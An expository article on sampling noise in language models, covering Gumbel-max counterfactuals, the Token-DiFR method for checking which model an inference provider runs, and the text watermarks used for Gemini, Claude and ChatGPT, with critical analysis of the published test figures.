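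| Trained | Replayed noise | Summaries, similarity | Summaries, validity | Essays, similarity | Essays, validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| No | Yes | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Yes | No | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The gain in validity comes from the training. In the trained model, the noise makes summaries somewhat more similar with almost no loss of validity, but it doubles the similarity of essays and reduces their validity by a third.

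Four teachers compared these rewrites with those of an untrained model told to make minimal edits. In 200 comparisons of summaries, they judged the noise-based version more similar to the student's text 64 times and the other version 39 times, with 97 ties. They did not find the noise-based version significantly more useful overall.

### Whether Gumbel-max is the right causal model

The main objection to these counterfactuals is that no amount of observed text can show that the Gumbel mechanism is the right one. Inverse transform sampling gives every token the same probability as Gumbel-max sampling does, both before and after any change, but it can give a different answer when someone replays the noise. In an earlier example, a rise in A's probability made inverse transform sampling switch from C to B, which could not have happened with Gumbel-max sampling.

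Counterfactual stability does not identify a unique mechanism either, because other mechanisms also have it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes in which the Gumbel mechanism favours one outcome over another without any basis in the observation. The paper proposes a causal model that does not depend on the sampling method.

Ravfogel and colleagues reply by citing Thurstone's model of choice, in which only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax. They acknowledge that their reason for adopting this model is precedent. Lorberbom and colleagues instead choose the mechanism to suit a purpose, and they train mechanisms that estimate the effect of a change with less variance than Gumbel-max does.

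The objection is weaker when the noise was recorded than when it was inferred. If the software used Gumbel-max sampling and recorded its noise, a replay correctly shows what that software would have produced. If the noise is inferred from text written by a person or generated by an unknown sampler, it is an assumption that Gumbel-max sampling describes how the text was produced. McNichols and colleagues accept this for student writing, and add that students plan and revise instead of writing one token after another.

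Conclusions about averages are safer than conclusions about individual cases because they don't depend on the sampling mechanism. In the census test, any exact sampler would give the same expected change in income, but the share of people whose income stays the same depends on the mechanism. Coupled generation avoids this dependence when it compares average scores, since any way of sharing noise gives the right expected difference.

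### Checking which model a provider ran

Many companies sell access to the same open models, and a customer cannot easily tell whether a provider runs the advertised version or a cheaper one. Providers often save money through quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They also make honest mistakes, such as a bug Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that had kept its software from selecting the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

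Running the model again and comparing the text is an unreliable check, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, using greedy decoding, gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs.

Token-DiFR requires the provider and the verifier to share a random seed. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which is faster than generating the reply again. At each position, it adds the shared Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to the logits to get a noisy score for each token. It then subtracts the noisy score of the provider's token from the highest noisy score.

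In the running example, the noisy scores of A, B and C were −0.61, −0.17 and −1.24. B scored highest, so the gap is zero if the provider returned B, 0.44 if it returned A and 1.07 if it returned C. A rounding difference can change the winner when two scores are almost equal, but it rarely produces a large gap. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages the rest over many tokens.

With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A slightly altered setup often still matches on more than 95%, so detecting it takes many tokens. The table shows AUROC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The values are restricted to false positive rates below 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

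| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model weights stored in 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory of earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For 4-bit weights, the paper's main result is an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, which covers all false positive rates. The table's 0.98 is more relevant to a verifier who wants to avoid accusing honest providers.

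### Numerical differences between machines

To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on two types of graphics processor, on a single processor and split across four. They pooled the gaps from these honest runs and flagged a provider only if its gaps were larger. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, pooling made almost no difference, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation in their main tests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest runs differed so much that the change in temperature went undetected. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

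Deciding which runs count as honest is partly a judgement. With this model, a correct setup that used different software, made by Hugging Face, had a larger average gap than the 4-bit version (0.06 compared with 0.05, not counting tokens that truncation excluded). Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main pool because they thought users should decide whether to accept such differences. A provider that used this software honestly could therefore fail the test.

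A check without a shared seed can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are on average under the correct model. This detects a wrong temperature well, but for some deviations, such as quantization, it needs about five to ten times as many tokens as a check with a shared seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matches that of the correct model. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model after this adjustment, because matching the average does not make the compressed model produce the same token as the correct model from the same noise.

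### Closed models and uncooperative providers

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the provider's exact sampling method and the seed, so customers cannot use it on closed models, although the companies that own those models can use it to check their own servers. If a provider watermarks its text, giving customers the noise would also let them detect the watermark. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extension to speculative sampling but have not tested it.

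Sampling at temperature zero uses no noise, so anyone can check whether a provider is running an open model correctly. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Replies from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision those companies advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

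Later methods need less cooperation from the provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text and looks for individual replies that are unlikely under the advertised model at any reasonable temperature, so it can look for providers that substitute a cheaper model in only some replies. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents. But text alone may not reveal a compressed model. In a test reported in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from the original, but did little better than chance when the same test used the eight-billion-parameter model.

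For closed models, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes that the provider commit in advance to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and attach a proof to each reply. The aim is for customers to check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the weights.

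## What is known from Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both watermark their chatbots' text with versions of tournament sampling. OpenAI began introducing a method related to Gumbel-max sampling in October 2026. Of the three, only Google has published figures from a test on its own users.

### The live Gemini experiment

Google sent a random fraction of Gemini (formerly Bard) queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Users could rate each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million replies and computed each rating as a share of all ratings. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

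If the two rates are shares of the same total, one should rise by exactly as much as the other falls. The mismatch may come from rounding, or the figures may be relative changes, which would explain it if thumbs-ups were about twice as common as thumbs-downs.

The fewer ratings the experiment collected, the larger the real difference it could have missed. The *Nature* article does not give the number of ratings or the width of the confidence intervals, and it is unclear whether the 20 million replies include unrated ones. The table shows the experiment's precision for different shares of rated replies, assuming that 70% of ratings are positive and that all ratings are independent.

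| Share of replies rated | Ratings per group | 95% margin, in percentage points | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | ±1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 100,000 | ±0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | ±0.13 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | ±0.04 | 0.06 |

If users rated 1% of replies, the experiment would usually have detected a fall in the thumbs-up rate from 70% to 69.4%, but not a fall to 69.8%. The real precision was probably somewhat worse because one person can rate many replies and replies that share context windows are not independent.

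The watermark could also make responses worse on one kind of task without changing the totals much. If a tenth of the ratings were for code, and the watermark lowered the thumbs-up rate for code by two percentage points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.2 points.

The experiment was also poorly suited to measuring variety between replies. Google's deployed version has only reply fidelity, because the software clears its record of used context windows after each reply. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this somewhat reduces variety. A user would notice the reduction mainly by asking the same question again. But Google assigned queries to the two groups at random, so few users would have received two watermarked replies to the same question unless the watermarked fraction was large.

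In a separate study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5. The answers came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model that other researchers can use to repeat the test, and Google published the data. The raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any measure. If each question received one verdict and half the verdicts were ties, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two preference rates would be about 2.5 percentage points. This study could also have missed a small loss of quality, but its raters judged correctness directly, while a thumbs-up doesn't measure it directly.

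Neither study measured how well Google can detect the watermark in Gemini's text. The article's detection results come from open Gemma and Mistral models, mostly at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, one version of the detector catches 95% of the watermarked texts it judges, because it gives no verdict when it is uncertain. The article does not specify whether Gemini's version of speculative sampling preserves the watermark's detectability or the speed of generation.

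Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* offers anyone a way to check uploaded images, video or audio for a watermark, but not text. Aaronson complains that Google "heavily restricted" access to its text detector, which made the watermark of limited use to academics who want to know whether students are using AI. He mostly refers them to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for typical features of AI writing and needs no key.

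### The European marking duty

Google introduced its watermark in 2024, before any law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the European Union's AI Act as their reason for watermarking. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how they can comply. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Bristows. Another firm, Slaughter and May, notes that the Code generally requires several layers of marking, such as signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is enough. Copying text out of a chat window removes the metadata, so the watermark matters most for ordinary replies.

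### Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026. Its post of 14 August, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text and places it in the family that began with Aaronson's 2022 proposal. According to the post, the watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose among words. This implies an unbiased version, with two candidates per match, but Anthropic does not give the number of rounds, the length of the context window or the rule for repeated windows.

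Anthropic reports that internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no sample sizes, scores or margins of error. It also cites Google's two studies, which support the method in general. Those studies used different models, and Anthropic's implementation may differ from Google's.

The post compares the watermark to a board game in which players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit. The analogy fits a key list like that of Kuditipudi and colleagues better than it fits Claude's watermark, whose noise comes from the key and the last few words. It therefore leaves out the loss of variety when noise repeats.

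### Which Claude text carries it

Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that the watermark covers. The list now has 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own products and API and in text from Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says the watermark is global because the company has no durable way to limit it to one region.

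Six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) come with a warning that their text may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k, which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens. Dathathri and colleagues point out that tournament sampling works with any settings that leave at least two possible tokens, so the mathematics does not require this limitation.

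Anthropic gives no reason for the warning. A lower temperature or stricter truncation reduces entropy, which weakens the signal, but a slight change in temperature would hardly matter. The software that serves these older models may handle custom settings separately. Newer models may not need the warning because several frontier models no longer accept custom sampling settings, as Aboulalaâ reports.

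Anthropic promised a detection API in August and now offers it as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. In November, Stellman found in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that most people still could not test a text. One reason to restrict access is that anyone who can query a detector freely can keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it.

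Even a correct detection does not establish that Claude was the author. If a student writes an essay in French and has Claude translate it, the whole English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A teacher who concluded that Claude had written the essay would be wrong, but false positive rates do not include this kind of mistake. Anthropic also warns that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the changes may be too few to detect.

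### Exact answers and code

Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where the output has to be exact, such as at the token after "2 + 2 =". Read literally, this means the software switches the watermark off at such positions, although tournament sampling doesn't require that, because a keyed draw has very little effect on a nearly certain token.

Suppose "4" has probability 0.999 and one wrong answer has the remaining 0.001. If the wrong answer has a keyed value of 1 and "4" has 0, a single tournament round raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.002. If the values are swapped, its probability falls to one in a million. Averaged over keys, it stays at 0.001 for any number of rounds. The signal is also small, since the written token's expected first-round value is 0.5005, compared with 0.5 by chance and 0.655 in the running example. When a blog reader joked that a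 watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5", Aaronson gave the same explanation, that the next token there has almost no entropy.

Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic writes that the watermark would have "nothing to act on" when only one word is right, which fits this explanation better than a switch that turns the watermark off. The difference can matter when a key is reused. With plain Gumbel-max sampling, about one key in a thousand would make the software write the wrong answer every time this context window and these probabilities recurred, and the other keys would never do so. A many-round tournament behaves similarly. Switching the watermark off below some entropy would prevent these repeated errors and lose almost no signal, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic does this.

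Anthropic expects less watermarking in code than in prose. It also expects the effect on the program to be negligible "by definition", since the signal can use arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Aaronson is more optimistic about detection and argues that most code has plenty of entropy in its variable names, spacing and equivalent ways of solving small problems. Both could be right, because code can have less entropy per token than prose and still have enough for detection in a long file.

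The choices the sampler affects are not harmless by definition. It responds only to probabilities, and a model can be unsure about a choice that breaks the program. An unbiased watermark preserves the rate of such errors only on average over keys, so a single key can produce more of them, as one probably did in Sander and colleagues' HumanEval test.

### OpenAI after the prototype

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's original scheme. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it, but the company's leadership decided against it. Aaronson recalls that they mainly feared customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor that did not use one.

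OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which presents text watermarking as a response to the AI Act and calls it an early technology "with significant limitations". The new method, textGrain, will mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API customers anywhere can switch it on for some models, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

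The method has moved well beyond the prototype. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as combining the green list's randomness with the unbiasedness of Gumbel-max sampling. The method assigns Gumbel numbers to groups of tokens instead of single tokens. The detector converts the number for the written token's group back into a uniform value and applies Aaronson's score to it. An explicit entropy budget controls how much of the choice the watermark determines, and the rest stays random, which reduces repetition.

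A simplified version shows how grouping lets answers vary. In the running example, A (probability 0.5) forms one group, and B (0.3) and C (0.2) form another. The software chooses a group with the keyed Gumbel-max trick, using the groups' total probabilities, and then draws a token within the group with ordinary randomness. Every token keeps its original probability. The key determines the choice of group, which accounts for 0.69 of the 1.03 nats of entropy. The other 0.34 nats come from the ordinary draw, so the token can still vary when someone repeats the question. This also weakens the watermark, and the paper finds that textGrain is harder to detect.

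OpenAI also published detection rates. Rijo reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

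### Checking from outside

All these results come from the companies that run the watermarks. These companies must keep their keys secret, but they also keep most of their settings secret, which limits what outsiders can confirm about quality and privacy. Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user. MirrorMark and CertMark show that a provider could encode a user number without changing the distribution of the text, so reading the text would not reveal whether it contained one.

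An outsider could partly test whether accounts share a key by sending one prompt many times from two accounts and comparing which tokens are favoured. If every account has the same key, the same context window should favour the same tokens on both. Consistent differences would suggest that the key or message depends on the user. Matching biases would be reassuring only for those two accounts, and the comparison would be harder if the provider rotates its keys.

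Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a false positive rate in use, which is the most important missing number. OpenAI's 1% is a target in its tests, and it would be far too high for judging individuals. The companies may use stricter thresholds in practice, but then they would miss more watermarked text than the published rates suggest.

Researchers with access to a detector could measure its false-alarm rate by running it on text written before chatbots existed. If it raises no false alarms on n independent texts, they can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 texts. These would have to include repetitive kinds, such as contracts and song lyrics, because a detector that counts repeated values is most likely to fail on them.
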